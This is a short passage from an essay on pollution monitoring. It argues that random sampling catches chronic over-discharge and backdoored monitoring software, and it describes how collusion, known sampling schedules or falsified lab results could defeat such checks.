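Random sampling therefore protects well against a plant that regularly discharges too much, but poorly against a single act of contamination. Laboratory results may also arrive too late to stop such an act.

The argument for sampling against backdoors relies on this reasoning, and evidence from ordinary tampering gives it some support. In the Sichuan case, inspectors discovered the altered monitoring software by taking their own measurements, but they visited because the data looked odd. Random visits don't depend on such warning signs, which a backdoor might not produce if it leaves the raw readings intact.

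Sampling is not an independent check if the same people handle the monitor and the samples. A maintenance contractor who does both could set the false flag and fill the sample bottle with clean water. A plant that learns the sampling schedule can stop discharging before the sampler arrives. If the operator also uses the laboratory results to label training data, someone who falsifies the results can both hide the pollution from inspectors and poison the next detector.
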